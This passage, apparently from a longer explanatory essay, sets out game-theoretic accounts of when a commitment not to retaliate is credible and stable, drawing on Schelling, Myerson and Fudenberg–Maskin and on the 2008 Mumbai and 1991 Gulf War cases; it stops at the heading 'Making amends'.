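# Restraint under provocation: when a commitment not to retaliate is credible and stable

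## The problem of the provoked player

Restraint under provocation is the choice of an injured or threatened party not to hit back, or to hit back with less force than it could. Most of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from fields that adopted it, such as nuclear strategy and evolutionary biology. It covers when others will believe a promise to hold back, when holding back is the better response, and when it only leads to another attack. These questions arise for nuclear-armed neighbours, rival stags, and the companies and states now competing to build advanced AI.

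### India after the Mumbai attack

On November 26, 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba (LeT), a militant group based in Pakistan, began an attack on Mumbai that lasted three days and killed 166 people. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, writes in his memoir *Choices* (2016) that he pressed for "immediate visible retaliation". He wanted open strikes on LeT's headquarters or camps, and covert action against the ISI, the Pakistani intelligence service, which he considered complicit. He thought a visible response would deter further attacks and protect India's credibility abroad. It would also respond to public anger. According to the Belfer Center's *Revisiting India's Restraint in Response to Mumbai*, he told the American ambassador that he had "never seen levels of anger like this".

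India did not strike, and Menon came to think this was the right decision. The camps were tin sheds that LeT could easily rebuild, and the group had placed its buildings near hospitals and schools. A strike would have turned a terrorist attack into one more India-Pakistan dispute, with foreign governments calling for peace and blaming both sides equally. It would also have rallied Pakistanis behind their army, which was unpopular at the time and at odds with a newly elected civilian government that wanted better relations with India. Menon thought the Pakistan Army wanted a war scare.

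Restraint brought India some of what it wanted. The UN Security Council put senior LeT members on its sanctions lists, and Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states began to cooperate against the group. The results inside Pakistan were poor. The authorities arrested seven lower-level members, and the most senior of them carried on his business from jail by cell phone. In an interview published in the Pakistani magazine Herald, Menon also credits the policy with several years in which India could trace no incident directly to Pakistan. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because India improved its own counter-terrorism in the same years and Menon is defending a decision he took part in.

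He wrote that another such attack would make the same choice "virtually impossible" for any Indian government, and reported that since 2014 the Pakistan Army and the militants had been testing India with gradually deadlier attacks. On September 29, 2016, India carried out a retaliatory "surgical strike" across the Line of Control in Kashmir, which HuffPost described as the retaliation the nation had long awaited after the soft response to Mumbai. Operation Sindoor and a series of cross-border strikes followed in 2025, which The Wire judged the most significant military confrontation between the two countries in decades.

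### Provocation, retaliation and kinds of restraint

A provocation is an act that harms or threatens another player and gives it a reason to respond in kind. Retaliation is a harmful response to a provocation. A breach, which game theorists call defection, is an act that breaks a pattern of mutual restraint. Not every provocation is a breach, because strangers may have no pattern to break.

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) defines provocation and retaliation in a model meant to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so seldom use them on their own kind. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. In the model, two contestants take turns, and each move is a conventional tactic, a dangerous one or a retreat. A contestant provokes by opening with a dangerous move or by playing one in reply to a conventional move. A contestant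 retaliates by answering a provocation with a dangerous move. These definitions depend only on the moves and their order, so they require no judgement about motives, which are usually in dispute in real quarrels.

Restraint can be unconditional, conditional or limited. Unconditional restraint means holding back whatever the other side does. The model's "Mouse" player, for example, never makes a dangerous move and retreats if the opponent makes one. Conditional restraint lasts only while some condition holds. The model's "Retaliator" fights conventionally until the opponent makes a dangerous move, then responds with one.

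Restraint can also depend on the amount of harm. Iraq fired 39 Scud missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel, under almost daily pressure from the American president, did not respond. Moshe Arens, who was defence minister at the time, recalls in *27 years since the Gulf War* that only six landed in populated areas, killing one person. He had a commando operation ready and felt sure that the prime minister would have approved it if one missile had caused heavy casualties.

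Limited retaliation means responding with less force than one has available, as India did in 2016. India's choice in 2008 is harder to label. India avoided open force while pursuing the attackers by legal and covert means, and its government did not promise to do the same next time.

### One table, three games

The simplest model of the problem has two players, each of whom either holds back or attacks. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

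| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose both players choose at the same time and play only once. Attacking earns 5 instead of 3 against a player who holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a player who attacks. Attacking is better either way, so the only equilibrium is for both to attack and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and holding back in it is a sacrifice that the other player can exploit.

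Swapping the 5 and the 3, so that mutual restraint earns each player 5 and a lone attacker earns only 3, turns the game into a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to chase a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria. Nobody gains by exploiting a restrained partner, so the danger is mistrust. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for any player who thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in three.

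Exchanging the 1 and the 0 in the original table instead makes mutual attack the worst result for both players. This game is chicken, which Collins describes in *Strategic moves and commitment* as two drivers heading straight for each other, where the first to swerve loses. It has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. In both, one side attacks and the other gives way, so holding back against an attacker is in a player's own interest.

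By Menon's account, India in 2008 was closer to this position than to the prisoner's dilemma, because the government concluded that it would gain more by not attacking. The weakness of this position is that an opponent can attack again if it knows that the provoked player gains more by not retaliating.

### What the provoked player can credibly promise

A provoked player chooses after seeing the attack, and this affects which threats and promises are credible. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, analyses a crisis game in which the second player sees the first player's choice before deciding. The payoffs are ordered as in chicken: 1 for a side that escalates alone, 0 for both if neither does, −1 for a side that backs down, and −5 each if both escalate. The game has three pure-strategy equilibria, but two of them depend on a threat or promise that the second player would not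 keep.

In one equilibrium, the second player threatens to escalate no matter what, and the first player gives way. But if the first player escalated anyway, the second would back down, because backing down yields −1 and carrying out the threat yields −5. In another, the second player promises never to escalate. This promise isn't credible either, because if the first player holds back, the second gets 1 by escalating and 0 by showing restraint. In the remaining equilibrium, the first player escalates and the second backs down, though the second would have escalated if the first had held back. This equilibrium is subgame-perfect, meaning that every threat and promise in it would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this stricter test. Backward induction applies it to games like this one by solving the last decision first and working back to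 the beginning.

The same procedure, applied to the three versions of the table with one player moving first, gives these replies for the second player:

| Game | Lone attacker | Both hold back | Both attack | Restrained victim | Best reply to an attack | Best reply to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Retaliate (1 over 0) | Attack (5 over 3) |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Retaliate (1 over 0) | Hold back (5 over 3) |
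| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back (1 over 0) | Attack (5 over 3) |

In the stag hunt, the first player looks ahead and holds back, and both players earn 5. In chicken, the first player attacks and the second does not retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player also attacks, because the second would attack even if the first held back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has no reason to believe the other's promise not to retaliate, because a player who is attacked earns 1 by retaliating and 0 by holding back. If the promise were believed anyway, it would invite an attack, since attacking would earn 5 and restraint at most 3.

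The second player could instead commit to hold back if the first player does and to retaliate if the first player attacks. A first player who believed this would hold back, expecting 3 rather than 1. In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, the threat to retaliate is credible, but the promise to hold back is not, because the second player can get 5 instead of 3 by attacking a restrained first player. The promise is credible only if something binds the second player beforehand or makes attacking worth less to that player than the payoff of 5 suggests.

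### What could make provocation unprofitable

Immediate retaliation therefore cannot support a promise of restraint, because the promise rules it out. Either something else must make the provocation unprofitable, or the provocation must not have been made for profit.

The most familiar candidate is the prospect of meeting the same player again. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 today if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. Endless mutual restraint, which pays 3 each round, is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, of which 27 comes from future rounds. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 6, of which only 3 comes from future rounds.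 A lone attack on a restrained player gains the attacker 2 at once. How much future payoff the attacker risks depends on what the victim does later, for example whether it plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Animal fights support this, but they also suggest that retaliation shouldn't be given too much credit. Maynard Smith and Price found that unlimited aggression became the best strategy in their model when retreating uninjured was as bad for an animal as being seriously injured, as it would be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life. In *Game theory in biology*, which reviews fifty years of later work, Leimar and McNamara (2023) argue that whether animals fight dangerously is decided by how much future they have to lose, not by threats of retaliation. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because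 at most one can inherit the colony and the loser has no later chance to save herself for.

Provocations made without an eye to profit include accidents and bait, where the provoker wants the retaliation itself. Menon describes the Pakistan Army's interest in a war scare in much this way. Suppose that peace is worth 3 to the provoker, an attack that draws retaliation 4, and an attack that the victim ignores 2. Contrary to the usual reasoning, a credible threat to retaliate then gives the provoker a reason to attack, and a credible promise to hold back removes it. Bait and plain aggression therefore call for opposite replies, but they can look alike to the victim.

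### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on these games call restraint stable in at least three senses, and a pattern can pass one test and fail another.

The narrowest sense is equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two sufficiently patient players can meet this standard with a very harsh rule that theorists call Grim. Each holds back until the other first attacks, then never holds back again, so neither gains by starting a fight.

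A second sense is recovery after an accident. The harsh rule fails here because one mistaken attack ends the peace for good. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) calls strategies that can recover "error correcting". When players take turns, a strategy named Forgiver has this property but tit-for-tat does not, and two tit-for-tat players earn little against each other. Yet the paper also reports stable equilibria built on both Grim and Forgiver, so stability in the first sense is no evidence that a strategy can recover from an accident.

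The third sense is whether restraint survives the entry of more aggressive players. To study this, Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly one that no rare alternative can outperform once most of a population follows it. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Among Mice, which always show restraint, a Mouse averages 29.0 points and a Hawk, which always fights dangerously, averages 80.0. Unconditional restraint therefore does not survive the arrival of Hawks. Among Retaliators, a Hawk averages −18.1 and a Retaliator 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that a stable strategy must answer escalation with escalation.

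Their simulation does not fully support that conclusion. Leimar and McNamara note that other researchers soon questioned whether it was numerically correct. Even if it was, a Mouse, which is unconditionally peaceful, also averages 29.0 among Retaliators, since nobody there ever starts a fight. Nothing therefore keeps Mice rare, and once they pass 7 per cent of the population, a type that occasionally tests its opponent with a dangerous move does better than Retaliator.

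According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, every equilibrium of the repeated game has this problem, because some sequence of new strategies would undo it. Survival in the third sense is therefore a matter of degree, which can be measured by how wide a range of starting populations ends up at a given strategy. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó (2012) studied that range for patient players who occasionally make mistakes, and found that strategies that never forgive are not guaranteed a large one.

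## How a promise not to retaliate becomes believable

In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is credible only if the player first changes their later incentives or gives up the choice altogether. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, gave the classic account of how players do this and influenced the tests of credibility that game theorists now use. Myerson (2009) reports in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Selten remarked in 1964 that the cooperative game theory of the day had assumed away the commitment problems Schelling raised.

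### Threats, promises and what they cost

Schelling describes a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both men know that he will have every reason to talk once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Breaking his word would then hurt him, so the kidnapper can believe his promise and release him. The legal right to be sued helps companies in the same way, because few people would lend money to a firm they could not take to court.

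A player has to carry out a threat only if it fails, but has to keep a promise if it succeeds, because the other player has then done its part and expects the promise to be kept. A player who threatens more than necessary may therefore lose nothing extra, but one who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player who promises to hold back as long as the other does gives up 2 when both hold back, and a player who promises not to retaliate gives up 1 after an attack. The penalty for breaking either promise has to be larger than the amount given up. Schelling points out that a smaller penalty is just a loss, because the other player can see that it would not stop the promise from being broken.

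### Ways to bind oneself to restraint

The most direct method is to give up the means of retaliation. Schelling notes that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy its usefulness. He also thought that a country about to acquire a weapon for an overwhelming surprise attack might want to renounce it, so that a desperate enemy would not strike first. A country that gives up a weapon cannot use it against anyone, including attackers to whom it has promised nothing. Inspectors can watch it destroy missiles, but they may not find the ones it has hidden or know how fast it could build more. Disarmament can also weaken deterrence, since an aggressor has little to fear from a victim that cannot hit back.

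A player can make a promise not to retaliate more believable by handing the decision to someone else. In Schelling's examples, delegation mostly makes threats more credible, as when a creditor hires a collection agency that will not listen to pleas. Delegation supports restraint if the agent is more reluctant to fight than the player is, as a legislature might be if it had to approve every strike. The player gives up speed and control. Opponents can read the law requiring approval, but they may not know who would really decide in a crisis. The arrangement fails if the player can take the decision back, or if the agent can renegotiate and everyone involved would gain from a new deal.

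A leader can also stake a reputation on the promise, without disarming or using an agent. After announcing that the country will not retaliate, the leader would lose standing with voters or allies by retaliating, though how much they punish such reversals is an empirical matter. Schelling adds that both the commitment and the later conduct must be public, so a leader can evade the promise by striking covertly. The leader can also evade it by arguing that the latest provocation was of a kind the promise never covered.

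Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, thinks the most effective judges of whether a country has kept its word are neutral observers, who are neither under its control nor hostile to it. Its adversaries' beliefs matter most, but adversaries can't be expected to give an honest opinion in public. He also thinks a country's own voters tend to value resolve and sometimes see a leader who reassures an adversary as weak. Domestic opinion may therefore hold a leader to a threat more firmly than to a promise of restraint.

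A bond is something valuable that a player loses by breaking its promise. Rulers once exchanged hostages as bonds. Schelling proposed a modern version in which every American five-year-old would attend kindergarten in Russia, which he thought would rule out an American nuclear attack. The other side can see a hostage but not how much the sender values the hostage, so a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he is fond of her. A bond also fails if it is worth less than the player would gain by breaking the promise. With the payoffs above, a bond of 1.5 would stop a player from retaliating after an attack, which gains 1, but not from attacking a player who holds back, which gains 2.

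A third party can pay the provoked player, protect it, or punish the provoker. In the same game, a payment of more than 1 makes it worthwhile not to retaliate, but it does not discourage the provocation. To do that, the third party must take away more than the 2 that the provoker gains, through either protection or punishment. The provoked player gives up some independence in return for this help. Other countries can see troops and arms deliveries but not private assurances. The main weakness is that the third party has its own interests and may stop paying or protecting once the crisis is over.

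### Four kinds of costly signal

A player can also make a promise more believable by showing what it already wants. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two costly signals that leaders can use to do this. They can tie their hands, by arranging a loss that they will suffer only if they fail to do what they said, or sink costs, by spending money at once, for instance on mobilising troops. In his models, leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either signal. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs. The four mechanisms differ in when the signaller bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

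| | Later conduct does not change the cost | Later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller pays at once | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Signaller pays later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

A government that wants to show it will not retaliate for border raids can tie its hands by promising this publicly, so that a strike would embarrass it. It can sink costs by paying to move villages out of range, since it cannot recover that money whatever it does next. It can take on instalment costs by signing a contract to fund international monitors every year, even if it breaks the promise. It can pay a reducible cost by depositing money that it will get back only if it keeps the promise.

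Once the government has moved the villages, the expense is a sunk cost and no longer affects whether the government would gain from a strike. The move is therefore a persuasive signal of restraint only if a government that planned to strike would have found it too expensive.

In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when they were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision-makers in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that both tied hands and sunk costs influenced the members' assessments of resolve. Resolve is willingness to fight, so this finding supports costly signals of restraint only by analogy.

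Real actions can also combine the mechanisms. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observes that mobilisation costs money at once and raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive later. When he put both effects in one model, bluffing became possible in equilibrium. Withdrawing troops also costs money, but it should make attacking less attractive later because an attack would be less likely to succeed.

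### Reassurance by small steps

Schelling's remedy for mistrust is to divide a large bargain into small ones. Suppose two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat, so neither wants to give first. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment.

A dishonest player could keep small promises in order to profit from breaking a large one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd examined this problem in a 2000 model of reassurance. A trustworthy player in the model prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained partner, while an untrustworthy player prefers exploitation. Neither player knows which type it faces, and they play a round for lower stakes before the main one.

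Suppose trustworthy players have the stag hunt payoffs from the earlier tables, 5 for mutual restraint and 3 for a lone attack, and untrustworthy players have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, 3 for mutual restraint and 5 for a lone attack. Suppose also that each player thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round, even a trustworthy player attacks, because holding back is worthwhile only when that chance is above one in three.

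An opening round with payoffs half as large can reveal which players are trustworthy, if trustworthy players hold back in the main round only when both sides held back in the opening one. A trustworthy player then expects a total of 1.65 from holding back in the opening round and 1.60 from attacking. An untrustworthy player expects 1.70 from attacking and 1.55 from pretending to be trustworthy. Each type therefore reveals itself in the opening round, and two trustworthy players can cooperate in the main one.

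With these numbers, the opening round has to be worth between about 36 and 57 per cent of the main round to show whether a player is trustworthy. If it is worth only a fifth, an untrustworthy player earns more by pretending to be trustworthy (1.46) than by not pretending (1.28). If it is worth four-fifths, a trustworthy player no longer takes the risk. Kydd used the theory to explain the end of the Cold War, in which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that an aggressive government would have been unlikely to make.

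*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, with coercive bargaining, in which they have reason to exaggerate. A provoked country that wants to prevent the next attack without starting a war usually has to do some of both.

### Why deterrence needs restraint as well as resolve

In one of Schelling's games, a threat works only if it comes with a promise. The first player chooses whether to press a demand or yield, and the second player then chooses whether to strike. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

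| | Second player holds back | Second player strikes |
|---|---|---|
| First player presses | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| First player yields | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |

Without any commitment, the first player presses and the second holds back, because striking would reduce the second player's payoff from 2 to 1. Suppose the second player commits to strike if pressed. If the first player yields, the second still strikes, to get 5 instead of 4, and the first gets 0. Pressing earns the first player 1, so the first player still presses. If the second player also promises to hold back when the first yields, yielding earns the first player 4, so the first player yields.

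Myerson states the general principle as a subtraction. The deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to

P(punishment after provocation) − P(punishment without provocation).

Deterrence depends on how much a provocation raises the probability of punishment, so a mild country can deter more than a fierce one. Suppose the fierce country punishes an adversary with probability 0.9 after a provocation and 0.6 without one, while the mild country does so with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. A provocation then raises the probability of punishment by 0.3 for the fierce country and 0.4 for the mild one. If punishment harms the adversary by 10 units and a provocation gains it 3.5, provoking the fierce country raises the expected harm from 6 to 9 and leaves the adversary 0.5 better off. Provoking the mild country raises the expected harm from 1 to 5 and leaves the adversary 0.5 worse off.

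Even if the fierce country punished every provocation, it would raise its difference only to 0.4. It has much more to gain from leaving peaceful adversaries alone. In *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence*, Myerson (2007) thinks this is the usual position of powerful countries, while weaker ones more often have trouble convincing others that they would fight. He concludes that international limits on a great power's use of force may increase its influence. A promise of restraint can be enough even without a threat if the adversary attacks only to punish or deter earlier aggression.

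Myerson's argument is about restraint towards an adversary who behaves well. Deterrence depends on the difference between the probability that a country attacks after a provocation and the probability that it attacks without one. Promising not to retaliate lowers the first probability, which deterrence needs to be high. If a country that never attacks unprovoked also promises never to retaliate, the difference is zero and its own forces deter nothing.

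### Does restraint look like weakness?

The common objection to restraint is that an attacker learns from an unanswered provocation that the next one will go unanswered too. Menon's report of gradually deadlier attacks on India is consistent with this. In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Levine and Ohanian (2024) argue that the objection holds only under certain conditions.

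In the paper's model, a challenger can make a small probing attack and follow it with a larger one. Some challengers, called committed, always make the probing attack and then try to withdraw, though some are unable to. The others, called normal, attack only if they expect to gain. The defender is either strong or weak, depending on how much it loses by punishing an attack. Before learning which it is, the defender announces a punishment for each attack. It can later revoke the announcement in secret, but it loses something by doing so.

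Waiting saves the defender from punishing challengers who would have withdrawn anyway. Suppose that 20 per cent of challengers are committed and half of those withdraw after the probing attack. A normal challenger gains 0.5 from the probing attack and 1 from the larger one, so a punishment of 1.5 is enough to keep it out, whichever attack the defender punishes. If the defender punishes the probing attack, it has to punish all the committed challengers, or 20 per cent of the total, but if it waits for the larger attack, it has to punish only the 10 per cent who stay.

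Ignoring a probing attack need not reveal weakness if weak defenders would also carry out the threat to punish a larger one. Suppose that a defender loses 10 from a larger attack and 1 from revoking its announcement, and that 10 per cent of defenders are strong and lose 1 for each unit of punishment they impose. If a weak defender loses 3 per unit, its expected loss from the threat is 3 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. This is less than the loss from revoking the announcement, so both types ignore the probing attack and punish the larger one. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types behave the same way.

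If a weak defender loses 8 per unit instead, the same threat would lower its payoff by 1.2, and it would rather revoke. The defender's best equilibrium is now a separating one, in which the two types behave differently. A strong defender punishes the probing attack to show its strength, and a normal challenger then tries to withdraw. A weak defender lets the probing attack pass, and since restraint reveals weakness in this case, it suffers the larger attack.

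More generally, Levine and Ohanian show that separation cannot be best for the defender if

R > ψ × π × λ × (a + 1) / (1 − λ).

R is the cost of revoking, ψ a weak defender's cost per unit of punishment, π the share of committed challengers, λ the chance that an attempt to withdraw fails, and a the gain from a probing attack. In the example with a cost of 3 per unit, the right-hand side is 0.9, less than 1. Pooling is then best as long as the larger attack would do enough damage to be worth deterring. The stated conditions for separation are that strong defenders are sufficiently rare and have a low cost of punishment, weak defenders have a high one, and the larger attack is sufficiently damaging.

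In the pooling equilibrium, weak and strong defenders act alike, so the challenger cannot infer from restraint which type it faces. Deterrence comes from the threat to punish a larger attack. Levine and Ohanian therefore overstate the result when they describe restraint there as a sign of strength.

Their historical examples are also hard to test. Britain accepted Germany's annexation of part of Czechoslovakia, then declared war over Poland. They treat this as a case of pooling in which Hitler turned out to be a committed challenger, meaning one whom nothing deters. Because the model includes such challengers, it can explain any failure of restraint after the event by classifying the challenger as committed.

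Treisman (2004) argues that a state with several challengers and limited resources may have to concede to one of them to deter the rest. He argues that Imperial Britain did this successfully, while Spain under Philip IV tried to build a reputation by fighting and failed.

### Israel and the Iraqi missiles

Israel's restraint in the 1991 Gulf War depended mainly on a third party, the United States, which was leading a coalition against Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. The coalition included several Arab states, and Iraq hoped that missile attacks would draw Israel into the war and make it difficult for those states to stay in the coalition.

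The United States sent Israel Patriot air-defence missiles with American crews and warned the Israeli defence ministry of launches over a secure line. It also used aircraft and special forces to hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers, a job Israel would otherwise have wanted to do itself. After the war, Congress approved $650 million to help cover Israel's costs. The United States also made retaliation more dangerous by withholding the electronic codes that would have helped Israeli and coalition aircraft recognise each other.

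Israel kept the means to retaliate, and no bond or public pledge prevented it from doing so. But it let foreign soldiers help defend its cities, contrary to its tradition of self-reliance, and left the coalition to attack the missile launchers. It also risked its reputation for answering attacks. By Arens's account, Israel would probably have retaliated if a missile had caused heavy casualties. This makes the American offers look more like an inducement to wait than a binding commitment.

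The extent of Israel's protection is still disputed. The US Army estimated that Patriots succeeded against about 40 per cent of the missiles they engaged over Israel. The physicist Theodore Postol, who studied videos of the interceptions, argued that the rate might have been close to zero. A survey commissioned by the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, although supporters of the campaign say it forced the Iraqi crews to fire less often. If these doubts are justified, American protection did more to help the Israeli government resist public pressure than to stop the missiles.

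Historians also disagree about how much American pressure mattered. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir was cautious himself, and Israeli commanders could not be sure that their own operation would find the launchers. Restraint was a smaller sacrifice if an attack was unlikely to achieve much. American gratitude was also limited, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush asked Congress to delay $10 billion in loan guarantees that Israel wanted for housing immigrants.

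The effect on deterrence is equally contested. Critics of Israel's restraint argued that it had shown Israel's enemies they could bombard its cities without a response. Defenders point out that Iraq never used chemical warheads, possibly because it expected a devastating Israeli reply. That would fit Myerson's principle, since Israel had kept its threat to retaliate against a worse attack. The coalition's bombing did less to deter Iraq from firing at Israel because the bombing would have happened either way. Iraq kept firing until the last days of the war, but the Arab states stayed in the coalition.

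## When repeated dealings make restraint pay

Players who expect to meet again can sustain restraint without a bond, a third party or disarmament. Each makes its future conduct depend on what the other does now. This works only if both care enough about later rounds and the victim of a breach would respond as the arrangement requires.

### How patient the players must be

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual restraint pays each player 3 a round, a lone attacker gets 5, mutual attack pays 1 and a restrained victim gets 0. Suppose both players follow Grim, so that one attack leads to permanent hostility, and let d be the discount factor. Unbroken peace is worth 3/(1 − d) to each. A player who attacks earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the peace is at least as good if

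d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach, and the denominator is how far the attacker's payoff then falls. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 30 and a breach 14. With 0.4, peace is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7, so peace fails. If mutual attack paid 2 instead of 1, the punishment would be milder and the threshold would rise to about 0.67. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to attack forever does best by attacking too.

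Meeting more often makes restraint easier. Two players who meet once a year with a discount factor of 0.49 fall just short of the threshold. If they met every six months with half the stakes each time, the discount factor between meetings would be 0.7, which is high enough for restraint if each player can see a breach before the next meeting.

In chicken, permanent mutual attack is a poor threat because it is the worst result for both sides. The victim can instead threaten to attack in every later round while the offender gives way. Neither player would gain by deviating alone from this pattern, and it leaves the offender with a payoff of 1 per round, so the threshold is again 0.5. The victim must still get the offender to accept this role.

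### Why theory permits restraint but does not predict it

Permanent hostility and permanent peace are only two of the possible equilibria. Each player can guarantee itself some minimum payoff whatever the others do. In this prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1, which a player can secure by always attacking. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than its minimum. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carry out punishments.

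Some of these equilibria include regular attacks. Suppose one player attacks in every third round and the other never retaliates, while any additional attack by either side brings permanent hostility. The attacker's payoff averages about 3.7 a round and the victim's averages 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, neither gains by changing its strategy. The victim tolerates the attacks because permanent hostility would yield only 1 a round.

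The theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible between patient players, but it doesn't predict whether they will achieve it. Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when the future matters enough. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that subgame perfection places almost no limits on what players might do over any finite stretch of an endless game, so the theory is consistent with both ten quiet years on a border and ten years of raids.

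### Tit-for-tat after a single breach

Tit-for-tat seems more moderate than Grim because it answers one attack with one attack. Suppose both players follow it, but player A attacks in the first round while player B holds back. In the second round, B copies A's attack and A copies B's restraint, and they swap roles every round after that. Counting from the second round, B earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − d²). If B instead holds back in the second round, both hold back from then on and B earns 3/(1 − d).

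With a discount factor of 0.9, B gets 26.3 from retaliating and 30 from ignoring the breach. B would rather not retaliate, so the threat in tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect.

Less patience doesn't solve the problem. B prefers to retaliate only if the discount factor is below two-thirds. But A faces the same two totals when deciding whether to attack, because an attack starts the same alternation with A receiving the first 5. Retaliation would therefore deter A only if the discount factor were above two-thirds, where B would not carry it out.

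The Game Theory 101 online lecture *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* calls this a knife-edge condition, because tit-for-tat passes the test at only one discount factor. With the payoffs used here, that discount factor is two-thirds, and the strategy fails even there. If both players ever attacked in the same round, tit-for-tat would make them attack forever, which is worth 3 to each. A player who held back once would restart the alternation and earn 6. In *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kalai, Samet and Stanford worked out the exact conditions for tit-for-tat and found the same sensitivity to the discount factor in all the nontrivial equilibria of this reactive kind. They thought this sensitivity appeared to rule out these equilibria as reasonable solutions.

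B's preference for letting the breach pass assumes that A will not attack again. But if A knows that B will forgive every breach, A has no reason to stop. At a discount factor of 0.9, A would earn 50 by attacking in every round, compared with 30 for keeping the peace, while B would earn nothing. Even a single forgiven breach earns A 2 more than keeping the peace. B needs a response that reduces A's payoff by more than the breach added, and that B would still want to carry out after a breach.

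### Punishments that end

The simplest repair is a punishment of fixed length. After a breach, both players attack for a set number of rounds and then return to restraint. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an early version in which the punishment lasts just long enough to wipe out the offender's gain.

The offender gains 2 from a breach here and loses 2, compared with peace, in each round of mutual attack that follows. One round of punishment is never enough, because the loss comes later than the gain and so counts for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, the offender loses 3.4 over two rounds, which outweighs the gain. At 0.6 the punishment has to last three rounds, and the required length grows without limit as the discount factor falls towards 0.5.

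The victim is willing to punish because it expects the offender to attack during those rounds, so holding back would earn it 0 instead of 1 and would not shorten the punishment. Peace returns automatically because the players know in advance how long the punishment will last. When it ends, each faces the same choice as at the beginning and again prefers restraint.

In other games, punishing may leave the punisher worse off. Fudenberg and Maskin explain that a player who fails to punish must then face punishment, as must anyone who fails to impose that second punishment, and so on without end. With only two players, this oddly means that the offender must be ready to punish the victim for being too lenient.

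In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) showed that a short list of instructions can replace this endless series. Two players need three paths of play, one for normal times and one to punish each player. Whenever a player departs from the current path, even during its own punishment, the players start that player's punishment from the beginning. An offender who would gain briefly by resisting may still submit, because resisting restarts the punishment. Abreu proved that rules this simple can produce any path of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation) can produce.

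Abreu calls a set of punishments like this a penal code. The same punishment can follow every breach by a given player, whatever the offence. Players lose nothing from this in a model where the threat deters every breach, but they would lose a lot if breaches sometimes happened by mistake.

### Making amends

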